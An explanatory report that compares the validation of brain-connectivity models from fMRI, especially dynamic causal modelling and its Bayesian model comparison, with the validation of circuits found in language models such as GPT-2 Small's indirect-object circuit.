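# What disputes over fMRI connectivity models teach about validating circuits in language models

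## What do brain connectivity models and language-model circuits claim?

In brain connectivity modelling, a branch of neuroimaging, researchers use recordings of a living brain to infer which regions influence which others. In circuit analysis, a branch of AI interpretability (the study of how neural networks produce their outputs), researchers look for the internal parts of a language model that carry out a particular task. Researchers in both fields draw similar diagrams of boxes joined by arrows and propose them as the mechanism behind some behaviour. Neuroimagers have argued for years about when to believe such a diagram. Many of their disputes concern dynamic causal modelling (DCM), a Bayesian method that fits differential-equation models to brain recordings and compares the models. How far those disputes apply to circuits depends on what researchers in each field can measure and manipulate.

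### What fMRI records

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures neural activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. When neurons in a patch of brain become more active, they use more oxygen, and within about two seconds blood flow to the area increases, supplying more oxygen than the tissue uses. Deoxygenated haemoglobin disturbs the scanner's magnetic field and weakens the signal, so flushing it out makes the local image brighter, typically by less than one per cent. This change is called the blood-oxygen-level-dependent (BOLD) signal. It peaks about 4 to 6 seconds after the neural activity and takes roughly 12 to 20 seconds to return to baseline, according to Koc, Rakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical, Technical, and Analytical Foundations of Task-Based and Resting-State Functional Magnetic Resonance*.

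That delay makes causes harder to identify. Neurons act on each other within milliseconds, while most scanners take less than one image of the brain per second. Bielczyk, Uithol and colleagues (2019) point out in *Disentangling causal webs in the brain using functional magnetic resonance imaging* that the lag also varies between regions, between people and over time. If the signal rises in region A before region B, A's neurons may have become active first, or B's blood vessels may just respond more slowly.

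The BOLD signal can also mislead about neural activity, which analysts infer from changes in blood rather than observe directly. *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex* (Epp, Castrillón and colleagues, 2025) reports that in about 40% of voxels with a significant BOLD change, oxygen metabolism moved in the opposite direction. Voxels are the small cubes into which a scanner divides the brain. The 40% figure is disputed, because estimates of metabolism in a single voxel are noisy and much of the mismatch may be statistical uncertainty.

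A single voxel means little biologically, so before any causal analysis, researchers pool voxels into regions and treat each region as one unit. Regions drawn along anatomical boundaries can mix unrelated signals. Bielczyk and colleagues report that, in simulations, such mixing degrades every existing method for inferring causes from fMRI.

### From correlation to influence

Functional connectivity is statistical dependence, such as correlation, between the activity of two brain regions. Effective connectivity is the directed influence that one region exerts on another. Friston, Moran and Seth (2013) explain in *Analysing connectivity with Granger causality and dynamic causal modelling* that a researcher can test for functional connectivity without assuming how the dependence arose, whereas effective connectivity requires an explicit model of the causes. Effective connectivity also concerns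 the hidden activity of neurons rather than the measured signals.

A three-region example shows why the distinction matters. If region 1 drives region 2 and region 2 drives region 3, all three regions will correlate with one another even if nothing runs directly from 1 to 3, as *On nodes and modes in resting state fMRI* explains. For example, if each neighbouring pair correlates at 0.6, a simple linear chain gives regions 1 and 3 a correlation of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The three correlations would be the same if both connections ran the other way, or if region 2 drove both of the others. More correlations of this kind, however precise, therefore cannot distinguish the three networks.

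So a significant correlation between two regions supports a rather weak conclusion. *Advancing functional connectivity research from association to causation* (Reid, Headley and colleagues, 2019) says roughly that the two regions either interact, directly or through others and in an unknown direction, or share interactions with some other region. Correlations can still narrow the possible explanations. For example, in a three-region system, if regions 1 and 3 both correlate with region 2 but not with each other, both probably drive region 2.

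A connectivity model is a hypothesis about which brain regions influence which. It includes assumptions about how activity spreads through the network, how blood flow follows that activity, and where the experimenter's stimulus enters. Dynamic causal modelling (DCM) is the most popular method that uses such models. Its users rank candidate models by model evidence, which is the probability of the data under a model, averaged over the prior (the probability distribution they assigned to the model's parameters before seeing the data).

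In an ordinary fMRI study, the researcher controls what a person in the scanner sees or does but does not directly manipulate activity in any brain region. Bielczyk and colleagues note that to confirm that activity in the motor cortex causes movement, researchers must disturb the motor cortex, for instance with magnetic pulses, or study people with damage there.

### A language model as a graph

A language model takes in text and assigns a score, called a logit, to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Tokens with higher logits are more probable. The standard design, the transformer, does most of its computation with two kinds of component. An attention head moves information from earlier tokens to the current position. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP layer, transforms the information at each position separately. Both kinds of component read from a shared running total,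 called the residual stream, and add their outputs to it.

GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. It is tiny by current standards, and circuit researchers have studied it more closely than almost any other language model.

The nodes in the computation graph of such a model are its components, and an edge connects two components wherever the output of one can feed into the other. Because every component adds to the same running total, a head in layer 9 can receive information directly from a head in layer 2, so the graph has many edges. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, count about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 Small. The count depends on how finely the researcher divides the model. Splitting MLP layers into neurons, or giving every token position its own node, would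 make the graph much larger.

A circuit is a subgraph of this graph that researchers say carries out a particular task. Conmy and colleagues describe the usual way of finding one. Researchers pick a behaviour, collect prompts that elicit it, choose a number that measures it and decide how finely to divide the model. Then they remove components and connections one after another, as long as the model still shows the behaviour. What remains is the circuit, and they then interpret what each part of it does.

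A language model's architecture fixes which edges exist, so researchers don't have to infer them as they do in brain imaging. A circuit claim is about which of those edges matter for a task.

### The indirect-object circuit

The natural next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" is "Mary". Researchers call the task of predicting this word indirect object identification, because Mary is the indirect object of the second clause. It has become the standard test case for circuits in language models.

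In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out a circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small. They generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and measured the logit difference, which is the correct name's logit minus the other name's. Across 100,000 prompts, the difference averaged 3.56, and the model gave the correct name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

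The circuit contains 26 attention heads in seven classes. Its core finds the names, discards the one that appears twice, and outputs the remaining one.

- Duplicate token heads act at the second "John". They attend back to the first "John" and write down its position, which flags the name as a repeat.
- S-inhibition heads (S for subject) act at the end of the sentence. They pick up that flag and steer the next group away from "John".
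- Name mover heads, also at the end, attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

Two further classes, previous token heads and induction heads, detect the repetition indirectly. Negative name mover heads make the correct answer less likely. Nobody has established why, but Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads hedge against confident mistakes. When the researchers disabled all the name movers at once, the logit difference unexpectedly fell by only 5%, because other heads took over their function. Wang and colleagues added eight of these heads to the circuit as its last class, the backup name movers.

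They found this by working backwards, first looking for heads that directly affect the output, then for heads that affect those. They left the MLP layers intact throughout, although the model cannot do the task when it loses every MLP layer after the first. The published claim is therefore about how attention heads divide up the work, and it leaves much of the surrounding computation unexplained.

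### Removing parts of a model

To test a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and check whether the model still produces the behaviour. Ablating a component or connection means replacing its signal, because later components still need some input. Three replacements are common.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros. It is easy, but zero is an arbitrary value. Later components may rely on a head's average output, and Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results.

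Mean ablation replaces a component's signal with its average over a set of prompts. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences from the same template with three unrelated names, so no name repeats and there is no single right answer. This removes the information that varies across those sentences but keeps what they share. A head that was passing on "Mary" still signals that a name belongs there, but no longer which name.

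Resampling ablation replaces a component's signal with the one it produces on a single other prompt, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Sarah gave an apple to". Its defenders like it because the replacement is a value the component produces on some input, which an average may not be.

Researchers also choose whether to ablate a node, which replaces its output for every later component, or an edge, which replaces that output for only one. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies on choices like these and found that no two used quite the same procedure.

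### Scoring what is left

Faithfulness is how closely a circuit reproduces the whole language model's behaviour when everything outside it is ablated. A common version of the score, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, adopted for a benchmark of interpretability methods, is

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Here m is the behavioural measure, in this case the average logit difference. G is the whole model, C is the circuit with everything else ablated, and ∅ is the model with every component ablated.

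In an invented example, the whole model scores m(G) = 4.0 on the indirect-object task, the fully ablated model scores m(∅) = 0.5, and the circuit scores m(C) = 3.3. Then f = (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.8, so the circuit recovers 80% of the gap between the fully ablated model's score and the whole model's. This does not mean that the circuit answers 80% of prompts correctly or contains 80% of the mechanism.

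f can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, as Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) point out in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. A circuit that leaves out the negative name movers might well outperform the whole model. If m(C) were 4.7 in the example above, f would be 1.2. If a circuit does worse than the empty model, f is negative.

Wang and colleagues calculate the field's best-known figure differently. They report that their circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance, because its logit difference is 0.46 below the model's 3.56. This figure is the ratio of the two logit differences, with nothing subtracted for the empty model, so it is not equivalent to f = 0.87.

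In a harder test, they checked whether the circuit contains all the parts the model uses. If it does, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model should damage both equally. This was roughly true for random sets of heads and for whole classes of heads. But a deliberate search for exceptions found sets whose removal left the two as much as 3.09 apart, nearly the entire original effect. So the circuit does most of the task when it runs alone, but it is an incomplete account of how GPT-2 Small does it.

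### The two claims side by side

| | Connectivity model from fMRI | Circuit in a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Units | Brain regions, each pooling many voxels | Attention heads and MLP layers |
| Connections | Directed influences, which researchers must infer | Edges that the architecture fixes; researchers select those that matter |
| Data | Slow, noisy blood-oxygen signals, often a few hundred to a few thousand time points | Exact internal signals, on as many prompts as researchers care to run |
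| Score | Model evidence (in DCM) | Faithfulness |
| Intervention | Usually on the stimulus or task only | Ablation of any component or edge |

Circuit researchers clearly have better data and are better able to intervene than researchers who model brain connectivity. The two fields' scores also measure different things. Model evidence, used for connectivity models, measures how well a hypothesis accounts for recordings of an undisturbed brain, while faithfulness, used for circuits, measures what a language model can still do after researchers deliberately damage it.

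Others have noted similarities between the two fields. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, observe that researchers in both often locate a part that matters for a behaviour without explaining what the part does. They recommend an approach from neuroscience that explains a system at several levels together: what it computes, by which steps, and in which parts. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) discusses statistical issues and takes its title from an fMRI demonstration in which an uncorrected analysis found apparent brain activity in a dead salmon. *Trading places*, an essay in The Transmitter on methods that neuroscience and machine learning have taken from each other, warns that an intervention can lead researchers to attribute a function to the wrong part of a network.

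No detailed comparison of circuits with DCM in particular seems to exist. This report's comparison draws on two separate literatures, and its parallels rest on argument rather than on a study that ran both kinds of analysis.

Critics suspect three errors in connectivity modelling. Researchers compared a small, hand-picked hypothesis space (the set of candidate explanations that a study compares), so the winner might only have been the best of several poor explanations. The winning score depended on the prior, so other reasonable assumptions might have led to a different winner. And when researchers tested connectivity methods on networks whose true connections they already knew, the methods often failed to recover those connections. Circuit research may have similar problems. Studies leave some subgraphs out of the comparison, their results may depend on the choice of ablation and measure,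 and their search methods may miss a circuit that somebody has deliberately built into a model.

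## How does dynamic causal modelling compare hypotheses?

*Dynamic causal modelling* (2003) introduced DCM, which is now part of SPM, an open-source package for analysing brain images. In *A guide to group effective connectivity analysis, part 1*, Zeidman, Jafarian and colleagues (2019) use one experiment to explain every step of a DCM analysis. People in the scanner judged words and pictures by their meaning, and the researchers wanted to know how the left and right frontal lobes interact during these judgements.

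### Writing down a network

Researchers first choose which brain regions to model. They usually run an ordinary analysis to find where the signal responds to the task, then use DCM to investigate how those responses came about. In their example, Zeidman and colleagues use four regions, an upper and a lower area in each frontal lobe, and reduce the voxels in each to a single time series.

Researchers can't use model evidence to check their choice of regions. Model evidence is comparable only between models of the same data, and adding or dropping a region changes the data, as Stephan, Penny and colleagues (2010) explain in *Ten simple rules for dynamic causal modeling*.

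The next step is to describe how activity moves between the regions. The standard equation is

dx/dt = (A + Σ u_j B_j) x + C u

Here x is a list with one number per region, the level of neural activity there, and dx/dt is how fast each number is changing. The list u contains the experimental inputs. One input might be 1 while words are on the screen and 0 otherwise. The remaining letters are tables of unknown strengths:

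- A contains the baseline connections. Its entry in row 2, column 1 is the influence of region 1 on region 2, positive if region 1 excites region 2 and negative if it inhibits it.
- B_j contains the changes that input j makes to those connections. There is one such table for each input, and most studies are mainly about these changes, which researchers call modulations.
- C contains the direct effect of each input on each region.

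Suppose that V1, the first visual area of the cortex, drives V5, an area that responds to motion, and that attention strengthens this connection. With invented numbers, the row for V5 might be

dx_V5/dt = −0.5 x_V5 + (0.3 + 0.2 u_att) x_V1

If V1's activity is 1 and V5's starts at 0, V5's activity begins to rise at 0.3 per second without attention and 0.5 per second with it. The −0.5 is V5's connection to itself, which makes its activity decay with a half-life of about 1.4 seconds once the input stops. Every region has a negative self-connection so that activity can't grow without limit.

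Researchers express much of a hypothesis by choosing which parameters to fix at zero. Zeidman and colleagues allowed connections between the two areas within each lobe and between matching areas across the lobes, but not between non-matching areas across the lobes. They let words and pictures change only each area's connection to itself. A rival hypothesis about the same four areas would fix different parameters at zero.

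### Blood flow, priors and fitting

The scanner records blood oxygen, so each region also needs a model of its blood supply. Rosa, Friston and Penny (2012), in *Post-hoc selection of dynamic causal models*, give the usual one:

ds/dt = x − s/τ_s − (f − 1)/τ_f

df/dt = s

τ_0 dv/dt = f − v^(1/α)

τ_0 dq/dt = f (1 − (1 − E_0)^(1/f)) / E_0 − q v^((1−α)/α)

Neural activity x raises a chemical signal s that widens the blood vessels. That increases the inflow f, which swells the volume of blood v and changes the amount of deoxygenated haemoglobin q. The predicted BOLD signal is then

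y = V_0 [k_1(1 − q) + k_2(1 − q/v) + k_3(1 − v)]

where V_0 is the resting blood volume and the k's depend on the scanner. Rosa and colleagues estimate only two of the physiological constants in each region, the decay time τ_s and the transit time τ_0, because the data could not pin down all of them. These two let DCM attribute a late signal to slow blood vessels rather than late neurons. They also give it more ways to fit the same recording.

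Every unknown needs a prior. In the version that Zeidman and colleagues describe, a connection between regions has by default a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1/64, which puts 90% of the probability between −0.21 and 0.21 hertz. The default prior for a modulation is much wider, with variance 1 and a 90% range of −1.65 to 1.65. A connection that researchers leave out gets a prior with mean 0 and almost no variance, so the data cannot move its estimate away from 0. Two rival networks therefore use the same equations with different priors.

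Fitting produces a posterior distribution, which describes how plausible different parameter values are given the data. DCM assumes this distribution is normal and adjusts its centre and spread step by step. Zeidman and colleagues' model explained about 17% of the variance in the recordings on average. They found this unsurprising because they had not modelled the control trials or rest periods.

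Stephan and colleagues argue that poor fit alone can't produce a false inference, because model evidence already accounts for fit. But they stress that model evidence only ranks the candidate models, a limitation that critics emphasized in the 2012–2013 dispute.

### Evidence and free energy

The model evidence for a model m, given data y, is

p(y|m) = ∫ p(y|θ, m) p(θ|m) dθ

where θ stands for all the parameters. In words: draw a set of parameters at random from the prior, work out how probable the recording would be if those were the true values, and average over all such draws. A model that fits superbly at a few rare settings and badly everywhere else gets a low average.

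Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a DCM, so the software approximates its logarithm with a quantity called the free energy, F:

ln p(y|m) = F + KL

KL measures how far the fitted posterior is from the true one. It is never negative, so F can't exceed the log evidence, and improving the fitted posterior brings F closer to the log evidence. Penny (2012) notes in *Comparing Dynamic Causal Models using AIC, BIC and Free Energy* that DCM makes a further approximation when computing F, so this limit is no longer guaranteed, but he still found F the best of the scores he compared.

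Free energy equals accuracy minus complexity. Accuracy measures how closely the predicted signal follows the recorded one. Complexity measures how much the data had to change the prior. For a single parameter, Penny's formula for complexity reduces to

(μ − η)² / (2τ²) + ln(τ/σ)

where η and τ are the mean and standard deviation of the prior, and μ and σ are those of the posterior. The first term penalises an estimate far from where the prior put it. The second penalises a parameter that began vague and had to become precise. (Penny measures accuracy at the posterior mean. Other authors average it over the whole posterior, which shifts a little between the two parts but leaves the total unchanged.)

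Researchers compare two models by the ratio of their evidences, called the Bayes factor, or equivalently by the difference between their log evidences. If both models were equally probable beforehand, a Bayes factor of B gives the first a probability of B/(1 + B). The usual threshold is a log difference of 3, which corresponds to a Bayes factor of about 20 and a probability of about 95%. *Dynamic causal modelling of effective connectivity from fMRI*, a study of whether DCM results are reproducible, gives the conventional labels for Bayes factors: 3 to 20 is positive evidence, 20 to 150 is strong, and above 150 is very strong.

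### The same data under different priors

In *The connected brain*, Razi and Friston (2016) describe the study of effective connectivity as comparing models, such as one with a particular connection and one without it. The simplest such comparison shows how the prior affects the result.

Suppose the data alone put the strength of a connection at d = 0.25, with a standard error of s = 0.1. If the true strength is θ, the estimate d then follows a normal distribution with mean θ and variance s². Under "connection absent", θ is 0, so the evidence is the height at 0.25 of a normal curve with mean 0 and variance s². Under "connection present", θ has the prior N(0, τ²). Averaging over that prior adds the two variances, so the evidence is the height at 0.25 of a normal curve with mean 0 and variance s² + τ². Dividing the second height by the first gives the Bayes factor in favour of the connection:

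B = √(s² / (s² + τ²)) × exp[ (d²/2) × (1/s² − 1/(s² + τ²)) ]

With τ = 0.2, the square root is √(0.01/0.05) = 0.447 and the exponential is e^2.5 = 12.2, so B is about 5.4. With τ = 5, the square root falls to 0.020 while the exponential rises only to 22.7, so B is about 0.45. On the same data, the probability of the connection is therefore 84% under the first prior and 31% under the second.

The widths in this example can come from actual versions of DCM. Penny used an older version, in which the prior standard deviation was 0.5 for connections between three regions and 2 for modulations. The 2019 defaults are 0.125 for connections and 1 for modulations. Putting all four into the formula, with the same estimate and standard error and a prior mean of zero, gives the following results.

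| Prior standard deviation τ | Where the width comes from | Bayes factor for "present" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 2019 default, connection | 4.2 |
| 0.2 | Example above | 5.4 |
| 0.5 | Older default, connection | 4.0 |
| 1 | 2019 default, modulation | 2.2 |
| 2 | Older default, modulation | 1.1 |
| 5 | Example above | 0.45 |

Changing the defaults hardly matters for a connection here, but it doubles the Bayes factor for a modulation. None of these results would reach the usual threshold of 20.

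The score is accuracy minus complexity, and τ = 5 scores lower than τ = 0.2 because its complexity is higher. Going from τ = 0.2 to τ = 5 slightly raises the gain in accuracy over the "absent" model, from 3.0 to 3.1, because the estimate is no longer pulled towards zero. But complexity rises from 1.3 to 3.9. With τ = 5, most of the prior lies on strengths such as −4 or 7, which the data rule out, and these lower the average.

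The posterior, however, barely changes. It is centred on 0.20 under the narrow prior and 0.25 under the wide one, and both 95% intervals exclude zero. Under the wide prior, a researcher who looks at the estimated strength would therefore conclude that the connection exists, while one who compares models would lean towards the model without it. Statisticians call this Lindley's paradox. With more data, the comparison would still depend on τ, but the evidence for a real connection would eventually outweigh the effect of τ, because the exponential grows much faster than the square root shrinks.

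### Comparing models across a group

Most studies scan many people, and there are two common ways to combine their results. In a fixed-effects comparison, researchers assume that the same model is right for everyone. They multiply the individual Bayes factors, or add the log evidences, to get what *Bayesian model selection maps for group studies* calls the group Bayes factor. One person can decide the outcome. If eleven people each favour model 1 by a difference in log evidence of 1, and a twelfth favours model 2 by 15, then model 2 wins by 4, a Bayes factor of about 55.

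In a random-effects comparison, researchers allow different people to have different models and estimate how common each model is in the population. Stephan and colleagues recommend this for tasks that people can solve by different strategies, and for disorders that vary between patients. Outliers have little influence on the result.

Its usual summary is the exceedance probability, which *VBA*, a paper on a software toolbox, defines as the probability that a model is more frequent than all the others in the comparison. Even a high value may reflect chance differences between models that are equally common. A corrected version in *Bayesian comparison of explicit and implicit causal inference strategies* is

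φ′ = (1 − BOR) φ + BOR/K

Here φ is the ordinary exceedance probability, K is the number of models, and BOR is the probability that all the models are equally common. With seven models and a BOR of 0.5, an exceedance probability of 0.78 drops to 0.46.

Random-effects rankings can also depend on which models are compared. *Comparing Families of Dynamic Causal Models* (Penny et al., 2010) gives an example with 17 people. Model 1 fits best for seven of them and model 2 for ten, so model 2 ranks first. A third model is then added that closely resembles model 2, and it becomes the best model for four of those ten. Model 1 now ranks first, with seven people to model 2's six and model 3's four, although nobody's data have changed. This can't happen in a fixed-effects comparison, because adding a model doesn't change the difference in log evidence between the other two.

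### Families and averages

Penny and colleagues suggest testing for features that many models share instead of looking for a single best model. Researchers group the models into families, such as those with and without a certain connection, and add up the probabilities within each family. Every family starts with the same total probability, so a large family has no advantage over a small one. In the 17-person example, models 2 and 3 would probably fall into the same family, which would then win by ten people to seven.

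They tried this on recordings of people listening to intelligible and time-reversed speech. The models had three regions: P and A, towards the back and front of the left temporal lobe, and F in the frontal lobe. Sound could enter at one or more of the regions (seven options), and intelligibility could alter any number of the six connections between them, or none (64 options), which gives 448 models.

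Grouping the models by where sound enters gave seven families of 64 models each. The fixed-effects comparison put practically all the probability on the family in which sound enters at P alone. In the random-effects comparison, an estimated 44% of people have a model from that family and 27% have one in which sound enters at A alone, with exceedance probabilities of 0.78 and 0.19. Both analyses favour P, but only the fixed-effects result would justify near-certainty, and only if everyone's brain handles the task in the same way.

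No single model stood out within the winning family, and 16 of its 64 models remained plausible under the fixed-effects analysis. Penny and colleagues therefore used Bayesian model averaging, which weights each model's estimate of a connection by the model's probability. For example, if a model with probability 0.6 estimates a connection at 0.3 and the only other model leaves it out, the average is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.18. In the averages for the speech data, intelligible speech strengthened only the connections from P to A and from P to F.

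Averaging across models keeps a result from depending on a single model that only narrowly beat the others. It can't account for networks left out of the comparison, and if all the models share a poorly chosen prior, the average reflects that prior too.

### Scoring submodels without refitting them

Fitting hundreds of models one by one is slow. *Post hoc Bayesian model selection* (Friston and Penny, 2011) showed how to avoid most of that work with a technique now usually called Bayesian model reduction. Researchers fit one full model that contains every connection of interest, then calculate what the evidence would have been under other priors.

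The derivation takes a few lines. For any model m, Bayes' rule can be written as

p(θ|y, m) p(y|m) = p(y|θ, m) p(θ|m)

Write this once for the full model F and once for a reduced model R. If the two differ only in their priors, the term p(y|θ, m) is the same in both, and it cancels when one equation is divided by the other. Rearranging and integrating over θ gives

p(y|R) / p(y|F) = ∫ p(θ|y, F) × [p(θ|R) / p(θ|F)] dθ

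Every term on the right-hand side is either a prior the researchers chose or the posterior from the one fit they have already done. When R fixes a connection at zero, the integral reduces to the height of the full model's posterior at zero divided by the height of its prior there. In the example with τ = 0.2, this is 0.366 divided by 1.995, which is 0.18, or 1/5.4, and matches the earlier result. If the data make zero less plausible, the connection stays in the model.

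Rosa and colleagues tested the shortcut on 128 models of attention to visual motion. Fitting every model separately took about five hours, while fitting only the full model and calculating the other models' scores from it took under two minutes. The two methods' scores were almost perfectly correlated, and both chose the same best model for a real recording. That model had a probability of only about 0.16, so the faster method still left considerable uncertainty about which model was best.

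Speed lets researchers compare many more models, which partly answers the complaint that they compare only a few hand-picked ones. But Friston and Penny point out that eight regions allow 2^64 patterns of connections, about 18 billion billion, so for very large sets of models they use a search that discards the least useful connections in stages.

The shortcut also requires the full model to contain every parameter of every model being compared, and all the models to share the same equations. Friston, Litvak and colleagues (2016), in *Bayesian model reduction and empirical Bayes for group (DCM) studies*, note that this rules out comparing models of a completely different form. Rosa and colleagues point out that the shortcut assumes one noise level for all the models, whereas fitting each model separately estimates the noise for each. In their simulations, this made the shortcut's results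 more conservative when the models were very different and the data were clean, but it didn't change which model won.

Every score also depends on a single fit, that of the full model. If that model's posterior is badly wrong, or far from a normal distribution, the error carries into every score. Friston and colleagues also see an advantage in using a single fit, because separate fits can each get stuck at a different poor solution.

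### Are priors part of the hypothesis?

DCM's developers don't regard a score's dependence on the prior as a defect. For Friston and colleagues, the prior specifies a researcher's beliefs about a model, so changing it means proposing a different model. Claiming that V1 has a weak influence on V5 is different from claiming that the influence could be almost any size, and the scores should reflect that difference. Stephan and colleagues suggest that priors can incorporate knowledge, for example by basing a connection's prior on the apparent strength of the anatomical link between two regions.

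One of Penny's simulations shows how a prior can help identify the right model. He generated data from a model in which intelligible speech altered two connections, and compared that model with one that allowed only one to change. The wrong model fitted almost as well, but only with another connection set to about 1.5, compared with about 0.3 in the right model. With a prior standard deviation of 0.5, a value of 1.5 is heavily penalised, and that penalty mainly decided the comparison. The prior helped because the simulated connection was modest. If it had been strong, the same penalty would have counted against the right model.

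The defence is convincing when researchers have reasons for the prior width they use, but weaker when they use the software's default. Few researchers who propose that attention alters a connection have a view on whether the standard deviation of that change should be 1 or 2, and the change in defaults didn't come from a change in their hypotheses.

Users have several ways to check how much the prior matters. Under an early rule, from 2004, they accepted a winning model only if two simpler scores also favoured it, each by a log difference of more than 3. For each parameter, the Akaike information criterion (AIC) subtracts 1 from accuracy, and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) subtracts half the logarithm of the number of data points. Neither penalty depends on the prior's width, and Penny explains that worry about this width prompted the rule.

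He gave up the rule in 2012 because AIC and BIC tended to choose models that were too simple. In an earlier analysis of the speech recordings, which used whichever of AIC and BIC was more conservative, the top ten models averaged 2.4 modulated connections. Penny and colleagues used free energy instead, and their top ten averaged 4.5.

Penny suggested instead estimating the prior's width from the data, an approach called empirical Bayes. This takes little computation with Bayesian model reduction, which lets researchers recalculate the evidence for many widths from one fit. Friston and Penny found that if a parameter is needed to explain the data, the evidence peaks at some width above zero. If the parameter is irrelevant, the evidence keeps rising as the width shrinks toward zero. In the example above, the evidence peaks at τ = 0.23, where the Bayes factor is 5.5.

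But the freedom to adjust priors needs limits. If researchers could also move the prior's centre, the best-scoring prior would be a spike at exactly 0.25, with a Bayes factor of 23, which would merely restate the data. Friston and colleagues' group version, called parametric empirical Bayes, limits this freedom by requiring each person's connections to vary around a shared group average. *Limitations of Variational Laplace-Based Dynamic Causal Modelling for Multistable Cortical Circuits* (2026) reports that researchers increasingly use parametric empirical Bayes, although random-effects comparison remains common in some areas.

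Researchers can also compare the evidence for different priors. *Network discovery with large DCMs* compares 20 versions of the prior for each person. Friston and Penny recommend that anyone who uses the shortcut also refit some of the reduced models directly and check whether the scores agree, which tests the approximation rather than the prior.

There seems to be no agreed standard for how large a change in the prior a result should survive, but the formula for B gives a rough guide. Once a prior is much wider than both the estimate and its standard error, each doubling of its width lowers the log evidence by about 0.7 per parameter. A log-evidence lead of 3 that depends on one such parameter would survive four doublings. If the winning model has five more such parameters than its rival, and the data constrain each one separately, doubling the width of all their priors once would eliminate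 the lead.

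## What did critics of dynamic causal modelling object to?

Critics and developers of DCM argued in two exchanges in the journal NeuroImage. In 2011, the developers of a rival method claimed that DCM could only confirm ideas its users already had. In 2012, Gabriele Lohmann and three colleagues claimed that DCM's way of choosing between models was unsound. Other brain-imaging researchers then discussed the arguments on a blog, where some explained why they had stopped using DCM or kept using it.

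### Exploring or confirming?

The rival method was Granger causality mapping. Signal A Granger-causes signal B if the pasts of both signals together predict B's future better than B's past alone. Researchers can test one region against the rest of the brain, so they may find a region they had not thought to include. The method's developers, Alard Roebroeck, Elia Formisano and Rainer Goebel, therefore called it exploratory. They said DCM, by contrast, tests hypotheses "within a small set of models assumed to be applicable".

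In *Dynamic causal modeling and Granger causality*, Friston (2011) quoted the critics' paper and answered it passage by passage. He wrote that researchers now commonly compared hundreds of models, so DCM was exploratory too. But he accepted that researchers need some other analysis to pick the regions in an fMRI study. The two sides therefore disagreed less than it seemed. Researchers can use DCM to explore the connections among a fixed set of regions, but not to check whether they picked the right regions.

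Roebroeck and colleagues warned that an apparent influence between two regions might really come from a third that the study left out. Friston called this a misconception, because effective connectivity includes indirect influence. If region 1 drives region 2 and region 2 drives region 3, a model without region 2 would still correctly show region 1 influencing region 3. He added that estimates from part of a network often agree closely with estimates from the whole.

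This reply works for a missing region in the middle of a chain, but not for one that drives two others. If region 2 drives both 1 and 3, and its signal reaches 1 slightly earlier, a model of 1 and 3 alone may well show an influence between them that doesn't exist. Friston suggested using the experimental inputs as stand-ins for signals from omitted regions. That helps if the omitted region's activity follows the stimulus, but much less if it varies independently.

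In *A discussion of causal inference on fMRI data*, Poldrack (2013) published a long argument among neuroimagers that had begun on his Facebook page. One participant, Micah Allen, had attended workshops run by DCM's developers and, for a forthcoming paper, had used DCM to model the six or seven regions that responded significantly to his task. In a comment under Poldrack's post, Tal Yarkoni objected that the number of significant regions depends on how many people a researcher scans. Allen might have found 15 regions with twice as many people, or perhaps four with half as many. DCM can't resolve this, because model evidence can't compare a six-region model with a 15-region one.

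Roebroeck and colleagues also warned that models with too many parameters fit one recording well but generalise badly, so researchers must keep models small. Friston had the better argument on this point, because model evidence already penalises complexity. Researchers therefore don't need to exclude large models to avoid overfitting, provided their priors are sensible.

### How many models are there?

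Lohmann, Erfurth and colleagues (2012), in *Critical comments on dynamic causal modelling*, challenged DCM on the explosion in the number of possible models, the validity of its model selection procedure, and its validation. Friston, Daunizeau and Stephan (2013) defended the method in *Model selection and gobbledygook*, and Michael Breakspear published a separate comment. Lohmann, Erfurth and colleagues (2013) answered both in *Response to commentaries on our paper* and called the debate long overdue, given how long DCM had been around.

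The number of possible model structures grows rapidly with the number of regions. Each of n regions could send a connection to each of the others, which makes n(n − 1) possible directed connections. Each may be present or absent, so there are 2^(n(n−1)) possible structures. Three regions allow 2^6 = 64, and four allow 2^12 = 4,096.

Experimental inputs add many more. Aranyi, Nagy and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing Network Search Algorithms Developed for Dynamic Causal Modeling*, give the number of possible models N for n regions and i inputs:

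log₂ N = (n² − n) + i n² + i n

The first term counts the connections between regions. The second counts the connections that an input could alter, including each region's connection to itself, and the third counts the regions that an input could drive directly.

| Regions | Possible connections | Structures | Models with one input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 256 |
| 3 | 6 | 64 | 262,144 |
| 4 | 12 | 4,096 | 4.3 billion |
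| 5 | 20 | 1,048,576 | 1.1 × 10^15 |
| 6 | 30 | 1.1 billion | 4.7 × 10^21 |

Published comparisons covered only a tiny fraction of the possible models. For example, *Dynamic causal modelling of effective connectivity from fMRI* compared 48 models, which combined six patterns of connections with eight ways the task could alter those connections.

Leaving models out can make a result look far more certain than it is, and researchers can't tell from the smaller comparison that a better model is missing. Suppose three models have log evidences of −100, −110 and −113, and a study omits the first. The second beats the third by 3, so the researchers report it with a probability of 95%. If they had included the first model, the second would have had a probability of about 0.005%.

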